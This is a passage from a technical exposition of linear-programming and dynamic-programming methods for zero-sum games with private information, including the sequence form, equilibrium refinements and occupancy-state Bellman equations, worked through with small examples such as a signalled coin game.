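which is not linear. The objective would be wrong as well, since maximising player 1's payoff over joint frequencies would choose player 2's policy in player 1's favour.

### Deriving the programme

The way out is to hold one player's weights fixed at first. Write $h$ and $a$ for player 1's histories and actions, and $g$ and $d$ for player 2's. The realisation weights of player 1 satisfy

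$$\sum_a x(\varnothing,a) = 1, \qquad \sum_{a'} x(haz,a') = x(h,a) \quad \text{for every signal } z \text{ that can follow},$$

and player 2's weights $y(g,d)$ satisfy the same equations.

As in the one-player version with realisation weights, chance goes into the coefficients. Let $c(s,h,g)$ be the probability that chance produces the hidden state $s$ and the observations in $h$ and $g$, provided that the players take the actions recorded there. Then

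$$R(h,a,g,d) = \sum_s c(s,h,g)\, r_t(s,a,d)$$

is a fixed number for each pair of histories at stage $t$, and player 1's expected total reward is the sum of $x(h,a)\,R(h,a,g,d)\,y(g,d)$ over all such pairs and actions. This sum is linear in $x$ for fixed $y$, and linear in $y$ for fixed $x$.

If player 1's weights are fixed, player 2 faces an ordinary decision problem with a hidden state. Player 2's best response minimises a linear function of $y$ under the flow constraints, so it is a history programme written with realisation weights. Its dual has one value $v(g)$ for each of player 2's histories:

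$$\max_v \; v(\varnothing) \quad \text{subject to} \quad v(g) \le \sum_{h,a} x(h,a)\,R(h,a,g,d) + \sum_z v(gdz) \;\; \text{for all } g, d,$$

where values after the last stage are zero. By strong duality, the maximum is the payoff that $x$ guarantees player 1.

In this dual, player 1's weights multiply only fixed numbers. The constraints therefore stay linear if $x$ becomes a variable too. Player 1 wants the largest guarantee, and the dual is already a maximisation, so the two merge into the sequence-form programme:

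$$\begin{aligned}
\max_{x \ge 0,\; v} \;\; & v(\varnothing)\\
\text{subject to} \;\; & v(g) \le \sum_{h,a} x(h,a)\,R(h,a,g,d) + \sum_z v(gdz) \quad \text{for all } g, d,\\
& \sum_a x(\varnothing,a) = 1, \qquad \sum_{a'} x(haz,a') = x(h,a) \quad \text{for all } h, a, z.
\end{aligned}$$

Switching to the dual removes the minimisation inside the maximisation and the products of $x$ and $y$. The resulting programme represents player 1 by weights, as in an occupancy programme, and player 2 by values, as in a value programme.

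In *Computing Equilibria for Two-Person Games*, von Stengel (1999) derives the programme this way, starting from player 2's side, and shows that its dual is the corresponding programme for the other player. The multiplier of the inequality for $(g,d)$ is player 2's weight $y(g,d)$, and the multipliers of player 1's flow constraints are the values of that player's histories. Solving one programme therefore yields optimal policies for both players, and the equality of the two optimal values proves the minimax theorem for these games.

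### The signalled coin, solved

Player 2's dummy action at stage 0 makes $v(\varnothing)$ the sum of the values after the two signals, $v_h$ and $v_t$. The programme is

$$\begin{aligned}
\max \;\; & v_h + v_t\\
\text{subject to} \;\; & v_h \le 1.5\,x_H - 0.25\,x_T && \text{(heads signal, answer heads)}\\
& v_h \le -0.75\,x_H + 0.25\,x_T && \text{(heads signal, answer tails)}\\
& v_t \le 0.5\,x_H - 0.75\,x_T && \text{(tails signal, answer heads)}\\
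& v_t \le -0.25\,x_H + 0.75\,x_T && \text{(tails signal, answer tails)}\\
& x_H + x_T = 1, \quad x_H, x_T \ge 0.
\end{aligned}$$

Each coefficient is a signal probability multiplied by a payoff. In the first inequality, for example, heads produces a heads signal with probability 0.75 and a match is worth 2, so the coefficient on heads is 1.5. Tails produces the same signal with probability 0.25 and a mismatch is worth −1, so its coefficient is −0.25.

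After a heads signal, tails is player 2's better answer if $x_H$ is above 2/11. After a tails signal, heads is better if $x_H$ is below 2/3, and tails if it is above. The objective is therefore $3x_H - 1$ below 2/11, $0.25\,x_H - 0.5$ between 2/11 and 2/3, and $1 - 2x_H$ above 2/3. It rises until $x_H = 2/3$ and then falls, so the best choice is $x_H = 2/3$, with $v_h = -5/12$, $v_t = 1/12$ and a value of $-1/3$.

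| Signal | Answer | Right-hand side | Slack | Dual variable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| heads | heads | 11/12 | 4/3 | 0 |
| heads | tails | −5/12 | 0 | 1 |
| tails | heads | 1/12 | 0 | 8/9 |
| tails | tails | 1/12 | 0 | 1/9 |

The dual variables give player 2's optimal policy. Player 2 always answers a heads signal with tails, and answers a tails signal with heads 8/9 of the time. The multiplier of the equation $x_H + x_T = 1$ is the value of the game, $-1/3$.

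The dual programme confirms these numbers. Player 2 minimises $u$ subject to

$$\begin{aligned}
u &\ge 1.5\,y_{hH} - 0.75\,y_{hT} + 0.5\,y_{tH} - 0.25\,y_{tT},\\
u &\ge -0.25\,y_{hH} + 0.25\,y_{hT} - 0.75\,y_{tH} + 0.75\,y_{tT},
\end{aligned}$$

with $y_{hH} + y_{hT} = 1$ and $y_{tH} + y_{tT} = 1$. The right-hand sides are player 1's expected payoffs from heads and from tails. With $y_{hT} = 1$ and $y_{tH} = 8/9$, both are $-1/3$.

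Player 2 has to randomise even though the signal is informative. If player 2 always picked the opposite of the signal, player 1 could pick heads every time and lose only 1/4 on average. Choosing by flipping a fair coin guarantees player 1 only $-3/8$, so that strategy has an exploitability of 1/24.

The values $v_h$ and $v_t$ are player 1's expected payoffs after each signal, multiplied by the probability of that signal. A tails signal occurs with probability 5/12, and player 1's expected payoff after it is 1/5, so $v_t = 1/12$. Kovařík and colleagues define the counterfactual values used in many game-solving algorithms with the same kind of scaling, by the probability that chance and the other player lead to a history. The value of the game without a signal is also 1/5, and player 1 then picks heads with probability 2/5, which is the same as player 2's belief in heads after a tails signal.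 The signal is worth $1/5 + 1/3 = 8/15$ to player 2, and all of this gain comes from heads signals.

### Recovering the policies, and why perfect recall matters

Each player in the signalled coin makes only one real choice, so the weights are already action probabilities. In general, the recovery rule divides by the weight of the sequence leading to the history:

$$\pi_1(a' \mid haz) = \frac{x(haz,a')}{x(h,a)}, \qquad \pi_2(d' \mid gdz) = \frac{y(gdz,d')}{y(g,d)}.$$

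Suppose a player first chooses left or right and, after left, chooses up or down. If the weight of "left" is 0.6 and the weight of "left, up" is 0.4, the player chooses up with probability 0.4/0.6 = 2/3 after choosing left. As before, any probabilities can be used after a sequence with weight zero.

The solver reports player 2's weights as dual variables, and some solvers reverse their signs. Like all realisation weights, they are not frequencies.

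The flow constraints rely on perfect recall. A player who remembers everything reaches each history by only one sequence of their own actions, so a single equation can pass that sequence's weight on to the actions available there. For a player who forgets, like the night-shift worker in the previous section, the constraints would become nonlinear. Both players need perfect recall because the programme represents one by the weights and the other by a best response, which must itself be a linear programme.

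With perfect recall, a player's realisation weights contain everything about the player's policy that affects the outcome. Two random mixtures over complete plans give the same outcome probabilities against every opponent exactly when they have the same realisation weights. Each corner of the set of weights corresponds to a deterministic plan, if we treat plans as the same when they differ only at histories that they themselves rule out.

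### Origins of the sequence form

I. V. Romanovskii published the zero-sum result in 1962. He turned a game with perfect recall into a matrix game with linear constraints on the players' strategies, a type of problem that Charnes had studied in 1953. Yanovskaya extended the work in 1970 by weakening the perfect-recall assumption. Von Stengel reports that English-speaking researchers overlooked both Romanovskii's work and this extension for decades.

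Ponssard (1974), in *A Note on the L-P Formulation of Zero-Sum Sequential Games*, found a linear programme for a smaller class. Chance picks $k$ with probability $p_k$, player 1 sees $k$ and makes a move $i$, and player 2 sees $i$ but not $k$ and makes a move $j$. Player 2 then pays $a^i_{kj}$. If $x^k_i$ is the probability of move $i$ given $k$, player 1 solves

$$\max \sum_i u_i \quad \text{subject to} \quad u_i \le \sum_k a^i_{kj}\, p_k\, x^k_i \;\; \text{for all } i,j, \qquad \sum_i x^k_i = 1 \;\; \text{for all } k, \qquad x \ge 0.$$

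The dual contains player 2's action probabilities. Ordinary action probabilities work as variables because each player moves only once, so a player's own probabilities are never multiplied together. With $K$ chance moves, $I$ moves for player 1 and $J$ for player 2, the constraint matrix is $KI + I$ by $K + IJ$, whereas the payoff table is $I^K$ by $J^I$. If all three numbers are 5, the constraint matrix is 30 by 30 and the payoff table is 3,125 by 3,125.

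Player 2 learns something about $k$ from each of player 1's moves, so player 1's policy splits the initial belief into several posterior beliefs whose average is the initial one. Ponssard also used the programme to prove that the value of the game, as a function of the initial belief, is the lowest concave function that is nowhere below the value of a simpler game in which player 1 moves without knowing $k$. Where the simpler game's value is already concave, player 1 gains nothing by using the information.

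In 1992, Koller and Megiddo published a polynomial-time algorithm for games with any number of moves. They described one player by realisation weights but still considered complete plans for the other, which could lead to exponentially many inequalities. The ellipsoid method, an algorithm for linear programmes, can still solve such a programme because it needs only one violated inequality at a time, and a best-response calculation finds one. In 1994, Koller, Megiddo and von Stengel presented a method that avoids the long list of inequalities by using weights for both players. Its linear programme is proportional in size to the game tree. Selten had defined the same strategy spaces in 1988, but not for computation.

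Poker soon became the main application. Miltersen and Sørensen report in *Computing sequential equilibria for two-player games* that Billings and colleagues used the method for simplified versions of two-player Texas Hold'em with roughly ten million positions each, and that Gilpin and Sandholm used it to solve Rhode Island Hold'em, a smaller poker game.

All of these results start from a game tree. Kovařík and colleagues restate the sequence form for stochastic games with observations, where the histories come directly from the model's actions and signals. They attach the total reward to complete plays, and each entry of the payoff matrix sums over all plays that look the same to both players. Hidden states therefore affect the coefficients but add no variables. They say the programme applies to "perfect-information" games, but they must mean perfect recall, because a game with perfect information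 has nothing hidden.

The number of histories still grows exponentially with the horizon. In a ten-stage game with two actions and two signals per player, each player has as many weights as there are variables in the hidden-state problem of the same size. The payoff matrix can then have almost 300 billion nonzero entries, because nearly every history of one player may be compatible with every history of the other.

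### When one player controls the transitions

Games in which both players see the state don't need histories. With a finite horizon, the players can work backwards and solve one small matrix game for each state and stage. But a single linear programme over states runs into products again. If $q_t(d \mid s)$ is player 2's probability of action $d$ in state $s$, the value inequality for player 1's action $a$ contains the term

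$$\sum_{d,s'} q_t(d \mid s)\, p_t(s' \mid s,a,d)\, V_{t+1}(s'),$$

which multiplies an action probability by a value. Krishnamurthy (2016), in *Partially Observed Markov Decision Processes*, shows that these products make the feasible set nonconvex, and that they disappear if only one player controls the transitions. Suppose this is player 1. The transition probabilities then do not depend on $d$, and the action probabilities in the sum add up to 1. For a finite horizon, the programme becomes

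$$\min_{V,\,q \ge 0} \sum_s b_0(s)V_0(s) \quad \text{subject to} \quad V_t(s) \ge \sum_d q_t(d \mid s)\, r_t(s,a,d) + \sum_{s'} p_t(s' \mid s,a)\, V_{t+1}(s'), \quad \sum_d q_t(d \mid s) = 1,$$

with one inequality for each $t$, $s$ and $a$. Its dual contains the controller's occupancy measure:

$$\max_{x \ge 0,\,w} \sum_{t,s} w_t(s) \quad \text{subject to} \quad w_t(s) \le \sum_a x_t(s,a)\, r_t(s,a,d) \;\; \text{for all } t,s,d,$$

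together with the usual flow constraints. Joint frequencies are unnecessary because the opponent does not influence how often the game visits each state.

The maintenance problem becomes such a game if a rival guesses at each stage whether the owner will run or service the machine. Both see its condition, and each correct guess costs the owner 9. The owner's best policy is to run or service the machine with equal probability, whatever its condition. Each action then has frequency 0.5 at stage 0 and, at stage 1, 0.375 on a good machine and 0.125 on a bad one. The rival guesses "run" with probability 13/18 at stage 0 and, at stage 1, 5/6 for a good machine and 7/18 for a bad one. The value is 4, compared with 17 without the rival. Running a good machine is less attractive at stage 0 than at stage 1, because the machine may break down before it can earn again, so the rival needs to guess "run"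 less often to deter the owner from running it.

In *Constrained Markov games with transition probabilities controlled by a single player*, Altman, Sarkar and Solan derive the discounted version in the same way as the sequence form. They fix the other player's policy, write the controller's best response as a linear programme over values, and then let that policy vary. They credit the earlier linear programmes to Hordijk and Kallenberg (1981).

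The extension by Altman and colleagues gives both players side constraints. The controller's limits apply to expected discounted costs, as in a constrained Markov decision process. The other player's limits apply to the planned action probabilities in each state, regardless of how often the game visits it. They compare these limits to a subscription, where the customer pays in advance for planned use. The programme remains linear if the costs in the controller's constraints depend only on the state and the controller's actions. If they also depend on the other player's actions, the penalty for breaking a limit multiplies that player's action probabilities, and the programme becomes bilinear.

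### Optimal policies that return gifts

An optimal solution of the sequence-form programme guarantees the value of the game, but it may prescribe bad play after the opponent has made a mistake. Miltersen and Sørensen illustrate this with the game Guess-the-Ace. A dealer shuffles a standard deck. Player 1 can then either end the game with no payment or offer player 2 $1,000 for guessing correctly whether the top card is the ace of spades. Player 2 should guess that it is not, which is right 51 times out of 52.

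Let $x_O$ be the probability that player 1 makes the offer. The programme maximises $v$ subject to

$$v \le -\frac{1000}{52}\,x_O \quad \text{(guess "ace")}, \qquad v \le -\frac{51{,}000}{52}\,x_O \quad \text{(guess "not the ace")}.$$

Player 1 never makes the offer, so $x_O = 0$ and $v = 0$. Both inequalities are then tight, and any two nonnegative multipliers that sum to 1 are an optimal dual solution. The game-theory program Gambit returned the policy of always guessing "ace". If player 1 did make the offer, this guess would win about $19 on average instead of $981. The policy still has zero exploitability, because an opponent who wants to hurt player 2 would never make the offer.

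Koller and Pfeffer pointed out the weakness in 1997, when they presented GALA, a system that generates and solves large games. Selby found essentially the same problem in a simplified version of Texas Hold'em. A player who follows such a policy readily gives back whatever they gain from an opponent's mistakes.

The same problem can occur at histories that optimal play does reach. Miltersen and Sørensen solved a three-card poker game in which each player gets one card from an ace, a king and a queen, and a player facing a bet may fold, call or raise once. In the solution, player 1 checks with the ace, and player 2 bluffs with the queen with probability 1/3. Player 1 then calls, despite certainly having the best card. Raising could only help, but a sensible opponent would fold to the raise, so calling and raising have the same value in the programme. Here the policy fails to prepare for a future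 mistake, rather than failing to exploit a past one.

In a Markov decision process, one run of backward induction finds good actions even in unreached states. In a game with hidden information, the best action at an unreached history depends on the player's belief about what the opponent did to get there, and Bayes' rule cannot determine this belief because the history has probability zero. Refinements of Nash equilibrium therefore add requirements for such histories. One refinement, sequential equilibrium, requires every action to be a best choice given the player's belief, and requires the beliefs to be limits of those that Bayes' rule gives when both players take every action with positive probability.

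### Perturbed programmes

Small forced mistakes, or trembles, can produce these limits. Miltersen and Sørensen require every realisation weight to be at least a power of a small number $\varepsilon$, with an exponent that grows with the number of moves the player has made. In Guess-the-Ace, player 1 must then make the offer with probability at least $\varepsilon$. Player 1 now loses more on average when player 2 guesses "not the ace" than when player 2 guesses "ace", so only the inequality for "not the ace" is tight. Player 2 therefore makes the right guess, "not the ace", except for trembles that vanish as $\varepsilon$ goes to zero.

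Setting $\varepsilon$ to a small decimal number does not guarantee the correct limit. The value of $\varepsilon$ that suffices in theory is so small that writing it down can take more digits than describing the game. The practical version runs the simplex method with $\varepsilon$ as a symbol and compares polynomials in $\varepsilon$ by their lowest-order terms. The result is both a sequential equilibrium and normal-form perfect, which for two players means that neither uses a dominated policy. A policy is dominated if another policy never does worse and sometimes does better. The player with the ace therefore raises. In the theoretical version, such an equilibrium can provably be found in time polynomial in the size of the game tree.

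Refinements differ in whose mistakes, or trembles, a player takes into account. Marchesi and Gatti (2021), in *Trembling-Hand Perfection and Correlation in Sequential Games*, contrast perfect equilibria, in which players allow for their opponents' trembles and their own future ones, with quasi-perfect equilibria, in which they allow only for their opponents'. They also describe a general method by Farina, Gatti and Sandholm (2018) that finds, in polynomial time, the limit of a linear programme's solutions as its trembles vanish.

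*Polynomial-Time Computation of Extensive-Form Proper Equilibria in Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (Ganzfried, 2026) proves the corresponding result for a refinement that also ranks mistakes by how much they reduce expected payoff. If action $a$ has a lower expected payoff than action $c$ at some history, with every other decision held fixed, including the same player's later ones, then the probability of $a$ must be at most $\varepsilon$ times the probability of $c$. An extensive-form proper equilibrium is a limit, as $\varepsilon$ goes to zero, of policies that satisfy this condition and take every action with positive probability.

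To enforce the ranking by linear constraints, Ganzfried limits which action probabilities are allowed. With three actions, they must be a mixture of the six orderings of

$$\frac{1}{1+\varepsilon+\varepsilon^2}, \qquad \frac{\varepsilon}{1+\varepsilon+\varepsilon^2}, \qquad \frac{\varepsilon^2}{1+\varepsilon+\varepsilon^2}.$$

For $\varepsilon = 0.1$, these are about 0.901, 0.090 and 0.009. A player who maximises the expected payoff over this set gives the largest number to the best action and the smallest to the worst. Ten actions have over 3.6 million orderings, but 100 auxiliary variables per history can represent all their mixtures. Ganzfried says that Hansen and Lund had already combined such sets with the sequence form in their 2021 work on quasi-proper equilibria. The new version scales the whole set by the weight of the preceding sequence, so a player can change an earlier decision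 without having to change later ones.

The last step is to take the limit without losing the policy at unreached histories. In one of Ganzfried's examples, player 1 can stay out and receive 1, or go in and then choose between a good action worth 1 and a bad one worth 0. Player 2 has no decisions. The small chance of a later mistake makes going in slightly worse, so the equilibrium stays out. For positive $\varepsilon$, the weights are

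$$x(\text{in}) = \frac{\varepsilon}{1+\varepsilon}, \qquad x(\text{in, good}) = \frac{\varepsilon}{(1+\varepsilon)^2}.$$

Both go to zero, but their ratio is $1/(1+\varepsilon)$, which goes to 1, so the policy takes the good action if it ever gets there. Dividing their limits would give zero over zero, so the algorithm finds a description of the solution that is valid for all sufficiently small $\varepsilon$ and divides before taking limits. It returns exact rational probabilities at every history.

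Other refinements allow player 1 to go in, since going in loses nothing for a player who makes no later mistake. Ganzfried therefore does not claim that extensive-form proper equilibria are better than the alternatives for every purpose. The running time is polynomial in the size of the written-out game tree.

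## Solving the game stage by stage

The sequence-form programme handles all stages at once, with a variable for every history. Dynamic programming would split the game into stages and solve them from last to first, as backward induction does for a single decision maker. This is easy when both players see the state. When histories are private, the recursion needs a different notion of state, and combining the stage solutions does not necessarily give a safe policy.

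### When both players see the state

Let $V_t(s)$ be the value of the rest of the game when stage $t$ begins in state $s$. If both players see the state, these values satisfy

$$V_t(s) = \max_{\pi_1} \min_{\pi_2} \sum_{a,d} \pi_1(a)\,\pi_2(d) \Big[ r_t(s,a,d) + \sum_{s'} p_t(s' \mid s,a,d)\, V_{t+1}(s') \Big], \qquad V_T(s) = 0,$$

where $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$ are the players' action probabilities in $s$. The bracket is a fixed number for each pair of actions. Each state and stage therefore gives one small matrix game, which a small linear programme can solve. The recursion goes back to Lloyd Shapley's work on stochastic games in 1953. Buffet, Dibangoye and colleagues (2020), in *On Bellman's Optimality Principle for zs-POSGs*, count it among the successes of Bellman's principle of solving nested subproblems.

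In the guessing game between the machine's owner and a rival, the owner loses 9 for each correct guess. The matrix games for a good machine are as follows.

| Stage | Owner's action | Rival guesses "run" | Rival guesses "service" | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | run | 1 | 10 | 2.5 |
| 1 | service | 4 | −5 | 2.5 |
| 0 | run | 1.5 | 10.5 | 4 |
| 0 | service | 6.5 | −2.5 | 4 |

A bad machine at stage 1 is worth −1.5. Running a good machine at stage 0 therefore adds $0.5 \cdot 2.5 - 0.5 \cdot 1.5 = 0.5$ to the immediate payoff, while servicing adds 2.5. The value of 4 matches the value from the single linear programme.

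These small games also give the players their policies. An optimal mixture in the matrix game for $s$ guarantees $V_t(s)$ from that point on, whatever the opponent did earlier, because both players know that they are in $s$.

### Why private histories block the recursion

*Heuristic Search Value Iteration can solve zero-sum Partially Observable Stochastic Games* (Delage, Buffet and colleagues, 2023) lists what a description of a subproblem has to provide. The description must determine the expected reward and the next subproblems, connect the subproblem's solution to the solutions of those next subproblems, and yield a policy. The obvious descriptions don't meet all these requirements, as the signalled coin game shows. Player 1 secretly picks heads or tails, and player 2 answers after seeing a signal that is right 75% of the time. The game's value is $-1/3$.

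A recursion that used the pair of private histories as its state would let player 2 act on information that player 2 does not have. Player 2 cannot tell "player 1 picked heads and the signal says tails" from "player 1 picked tails and the signal says tails", but the recursion would solve a separate game for each. Player 2 would answer tails in the first and heads in the second, and would avoid a match in every other case too, so the recursion would return a value of −1.

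Player 2's own history is not enough to determine the best response to a tails signal, because that response depends on how likely player 1 was to pick heads.

The missing information is the policy that player 1 has followed so far. *Structure in the Value Function of Two-Player Zero-Sum Games of Incomplete Information* (Wiggers, Oliehoek and Roijers, 2016) therefore begins with a value function that takes as input the list of both players' past decision rules. This list is sufficient, but it gets longer at every stage. Many lists also lead to the same situation, for example when they differ only at histories that never occur.

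### The occupancy state and its Bellman equation

The occupancy state summarises this list. Write $\sigma_t(s,h,g)$ for the probability it assigns to hidden state $s$, player 1's history $h$ and player 2's history $g$. If player 1 picks heads with probability 2/3, the occupancy state after the signal is

| Player 1's pick | Heads signal | Tails signal |
|---|---|---|
| heads | 1/2 | 1/6 |
| tails | 1/12 | 1/4 |

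The central planner who works with these distributions comes from research on cooperating agents, and Buffet and colleagues carry the idea over to zero-sum games. At each stage, the planner chooses a decision rule $\pi_1(a \mid h)$ for player 1 and a decision rule $\pi_2(d \mid g)$ for player 2. If $p_t(s',z_1,z_2 \mid s,a,d)$ is the probability of the next state and the two private observations, the next occupancy state is

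$$\sigma_{t+1}(s', haz_1, gdz_2) = \pi_1(a \mid h)\,\pi_2(d \mid g) \sum_s p_t(s',z_1,z_2 \mid s,a,d)\,\sigma_t(s,h,g),$$

and the expected reward at stage $t$ is

$$r_t(\sigma_t,\pi_1,\pi_2) = \sum_{s,h,g,a,d} \sigma_t(s,h,g)\,\pi_1(a \mid h)\,\pi_2(d \mid g)\, r_t(s,a,d).$$

Neither formula needs the earlier decision rules. The update is also deterministic. Chance affects what happens in a particular run, but the planner tracks the whole distribution, and two decision rules turn one distribution into exactly one other. If $F_t$ denotes this update, the Bellman equation is

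$$V_t(\sigma) = \max_{\pi_1} \min_{\pi_2} \Big\{ r_t(\sigma,\pi_1,\pi_2) + V_{t+1}\big(F_t(\sigma,\pi_1,\pi_2)\big) \Big\}, \qquad V_T = 0.$$

It looks like Shapley's recursion, but the states are now distributions and the actions are entire decision rules. There are infinitely many of both.

The equation relies on the minimax theorem for the part of the game that starts at a given occupancy state. The usual proof requires the payoff to be linear in each player's policy, but here the payoff multiplies action probabilities from different stages, as in the example with two doors. The proof in *HSVI can solve zero-sum Partially Observable Stochastic Games* therefore uses random mixtures over complete plans, restricts them to the mixtures that lead to the given occupancy state, and extends Kuhn's theorem to convert these back into action probabilities.

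We can prove the Bellman equation by writing $V_{t+1}$ on the right-hand side as a maximum over player 1's later policy and a minimum over player 2's. This gives four operations in the order max, min, max, min. By the minimax theorem, we can swap the last two, so that player 2's minimisations are adjacent and merge into one over everything player 2 does from stage $t$ on. A second swap lets us merge player 1's maximisations in the same way. The result is the value of the game from stage $t$ on.

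The construction also applies outside games between people. In *Imprecise Probabilities Meet Partial Observability*, Bovy, Suilen and colleagues (2024) treat a POMDP with uncertain transition probabilities as a game against nature. They adapt the occupancy state to prove that an optimal policy exists for a finite horizon.

### The shape of the value function

A program cannot store a separate value for each of infinitely many occupancy states. In a POMDP, it can store supporting vectors instead, because the value is a maximum of linear functions of the belief. Wiggers and colleagues found a related structure in zero-sum games.

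Let $\sigma(h,g)$ be the probability of a pair of histories, summed over hidden states. It splits into a marginal and a conditional part,

$$\sigma(h,g) = m_1(h)\, c_1(g \mid h),$$

where $m_1(h)$ is the probability of player 1's history and $c_1(g \mid h)$ is the probability of player 2's history given player 1's. Now fix player 2's policy for the remaining stages. Player 1's best response after history $h$ depends on what player 2 may have seen, which is $c_1(\cdot \mid h)$, but not on how likely $h$ was. Its value is therefore some number $\nu(h)$, and player 1's overall expected payoff is $\sum_h m_1(h)\,\nu(h)$. This is linear in the marginal. Player 2 picks the policy with the smallest such payoff, so the value of the game is a minimum of linear functions. In other words, it is concave in $m_1$ as long as $c_1$ stays fixed. Swapping the players shows that it is convex in player 2's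 marginal for a fixed conditional $c_2$.

In the signalled coin, each deterministic decision rule of player 2 gives one supporting vector at stage 1.

| Answer to heads signal | Answer to tails signal | Payoff if player 1 picked heads | Payoff if player 1 picked tails | Average at 2/3 heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| heads | heads | 2 | −1 | 1 |
| tails | heads | −1/4 | −1/2 | −1/3 |
| tails | tails | −1 | 1 | −1/3 |
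| heads | tails | 5/4 | 1/2 | 1 |

If player 1 picks heads with probability $x$, the stage-1 value is the smallest of the four averages with weights $x$ and $1-x$. This is the same function of $x$ as the objective in the sequence-form programme.

Game theorists already knew of such shapes in repeated games with private information, including the concave values in Ponssard's work. Wiggers and colleagues say that those results depend on the players taking turns and the hidden state never changing, whereas their own theorem allows simultaneous moves and a changing state.

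The structure is especially useful for choosing player 1's decision rule, which changes how likely player 1's next histories are but not the distribution of player 2's history given each of them. For example, the signal is right 75% of the time no matter how player 1 mixes heads and tails. All the occupancy states that player 1 can produce at the next stage therefore share the same conditional part, and one set of supporting vectors covers them all.

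Player 2's earlier decisions change $c_1$, and the guarantee for the old vectors then no longer holds. Cunha, Castellini and colleagues (2023) remark in *On Convex Optimal Value Functions For POSGs* that the property of Wiggers and colleagues is not enough on its own to carry values over from one experience to another.

*HSVI can solve zero-sum Partially Observable Stochastic Games* fills this gap with a Lipschitz bound, which limits how fast the value can change:

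$$|V_t(\sigma) - V_t(\sigma')| \le \lambda_t \,\|\sigma - \sigma'\|_1, \qquad \lambda_t = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(T-t)\,(r_{\max} - r_{\min}).$$

The distance $\|\sigma - \sigma'\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute differences between the probabilities. For a fixed pair of policies, the expected payoff is linear in the occupancy state, which is a probability distribution, and lies between $(T-t)\,r_{\min}$ and $(T-t)\,r_{\max}$. It therefore changes by at most half the width of that range per unit of distance. Taking maxima and minima over policies preserves this bound.

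For the coin game at stage 1, rewards lie between −1 and 2, so $\lambda_1 = 1.5$. Moving from $x = 2/3$ to $x = 1$ covers a distance of 2/3, so the bound allows the value to change by at most 1, and it falls by 2/3. Moving from $x = 2/3$ to $x = 0$ covers a distance of 4/3, so the bound allows a change of 2, but the value again falls by only 2/3. Cunha and colleagues note that the bound can generalise poorly. They prove the stronger property that the value is a convex function of suitably expressed occupancy states.

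Combining concavity with the Lipschitz bound gives an upper bound for every occupancy state from finitely many vectors. For each stored vector $\nu$, computed for a conditional part $\tilde c_1$,

$$V_t(\sigma) \le \sum_h m_1(h)\,\nu(h) + \lambda_t\, \|\sigma - m_1 \tilde c_1\|_1.$$

The last term penalises using the vector with a different conditional part, and is zero if $\tilde c_1 = c_1$. The smallest right-hand side over all stored vectors is the best available upper bound. Lower bounds work the same way with the players swapped. Buffet and colleagues had used only Lipschitz bounds.

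### How a correct recursion returns an unsafe policy

For the coin game, the recursion finds the right value, $-1/3$, which is the maximum of the stage-1 value and occurs at $x = 2/3$. To recover player 2's policy, it seems natural to take a decision rule that is optimal at the occupancy state for $x = 2/3$.

At that occupancy state, tails is the only optimal answer to a heads signal. After a tails signal, both answers have the same expected payoff, so any answer solves the last stage. A solver might return heads, in which case player 2 would always answer with the opposite of the signal. Player 1 could then pick heads every time and get $-1/4$ instead of $-1/3$, so this policy has an exploitability of 1/12. If the solver returned tails, player 2 would answer tails whatever the signal, and player 1 could pick tails every time and get 1. The exploitability of that policy is 4/3.

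The error comes from treating player 1's earlier choice as fixed. At $x = 2/3$, player 2 does equally well however it breaks the tie, but its choice determines whether player 1 would have done better with a different $x$. Only playing heads with probability 8/9 removes every incentive to deviate.

Delage and colleagues show the same problem in matching pennies, where player 1 wins 1 if two secretly chosen sides match and loses 1 if they differ. If player 1 tosses a fair coin at stage 0, any answer by player 2 is optimal at stage 1, including "always heads". But if player 1 expects "always heads", they can win every time by also choosing heads. Delage and colleagues call such an answer locally but not globally consistent, and other authors call this a safety problem.

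The decision rule here is optimal at the later stage but unsafe from the start, whereas the policy in Guess-the-Ace was safe from the start but bad after an opponent's mistake. An optimal decision rule at an occupancy state protects player 2 only on average over the histories in it, and player 1 can change that average. Shapley's recursion avoids this problem because its matrix-game solutions protect a player in each visible state separately.

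### The two stage programmes

The remedy is to choose player 1's decision rule against several stored continuations of player 2's policy at once, and to let the linear programme determine how player 2 should mix them. In the coin game, two continuations matter. One answers with the opposite of the signal, and the other always answers tails. At stage 0, player 1 solves

$$\begin{aligned}
\max \;\; & v\\
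\text{subject to} \;\; & v \le -\tfrac14 x_H - \tfrac12 x_T && \text{(opposite of the signal)}\\
& v \le -x_H + x_T && \text{(always tails)}\\
& x_H + x_T = 1, \quad x_H, x_T \ge 0.
\end{aligned}$$

The coefficients are the two supporting vectors from the table. The solution is $x_H = 2/3$ and $v = -1/3$. In the dual, player 2 chooses weights $\psi_1$ and $\psi_2$ for the two continuations:

$$\begin{aligned}
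\min \;\; & u\\
\text{subject to} \;\; & u \ge -\tfrac14 \psi_1 - \psi_2 && \text{(player 1 picks heads)}\\
& u \ge -\tfrac12 \psi_1 + \psi_2 && \text{(player 1 picks tails)}\\
& \psi_1 + \psi_2 = 1, \quad \psi_1, \psi_2 \ge 0.
\end{aligned}$$

The solution is $\psi_1 = 8/9$ and $\psi_2 = 1/9$. Both continuations answer a heads signal with tails. After a tails signal, the first answers heads and the second answers tails, so the mixture answers heads with probability 8/9. This is the safe policy from the sequence-form programme. The dual has an inequality for each of player 1's picks, including picks player 1 does not intend to make, so it protects player 2 against deviations at stage 0.

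The general programme has the same structure. A stored continuation $w$ consists of a decision rule $\pi_2^w$ for stage $t$, a policy for the later stages, and a vector $\nu^w$. The vector gives upper bounds on what player 1 can still earn against that policy after each history at stage $t+1$. If player 1 takes action $a$ after history $h$, the contribution to the upper bound is

$$M_w(h,a) = \sum_{s,g,d} \sigma(s,h,g)\,\pi_2^w(d \mid g) \Big[ r_t(s,a,d) + \sum_{s',z_1,z_2} p_t(s',z_1,z_2 \mid s,a,d) \big( \nu^w(haz_1) + \lambda_{t+1}\,\delta^w(haz_1) \big) \Big].$$

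Here $\delta^w(haz_1)$ is the distance between the current conditional distribution of player 2's next history and the one for which $\nu^w$ was computed. It does not depend on player 1's decision rule, so $M_w(h,a)$ is a fixed number. Player 1's stage programme is

$$\max_{\pi_1 \ge 0,\; v} \; v \quad \text{subject to} \quad v \le \sum_{h,a} \pi_1(a \mid h)\, M_w(h,a) \;\; \text{for all } w, \qquad \sum_a \pi_1(a \mid h) = 1 \;\; \text{for all } h,$$

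and its dual is

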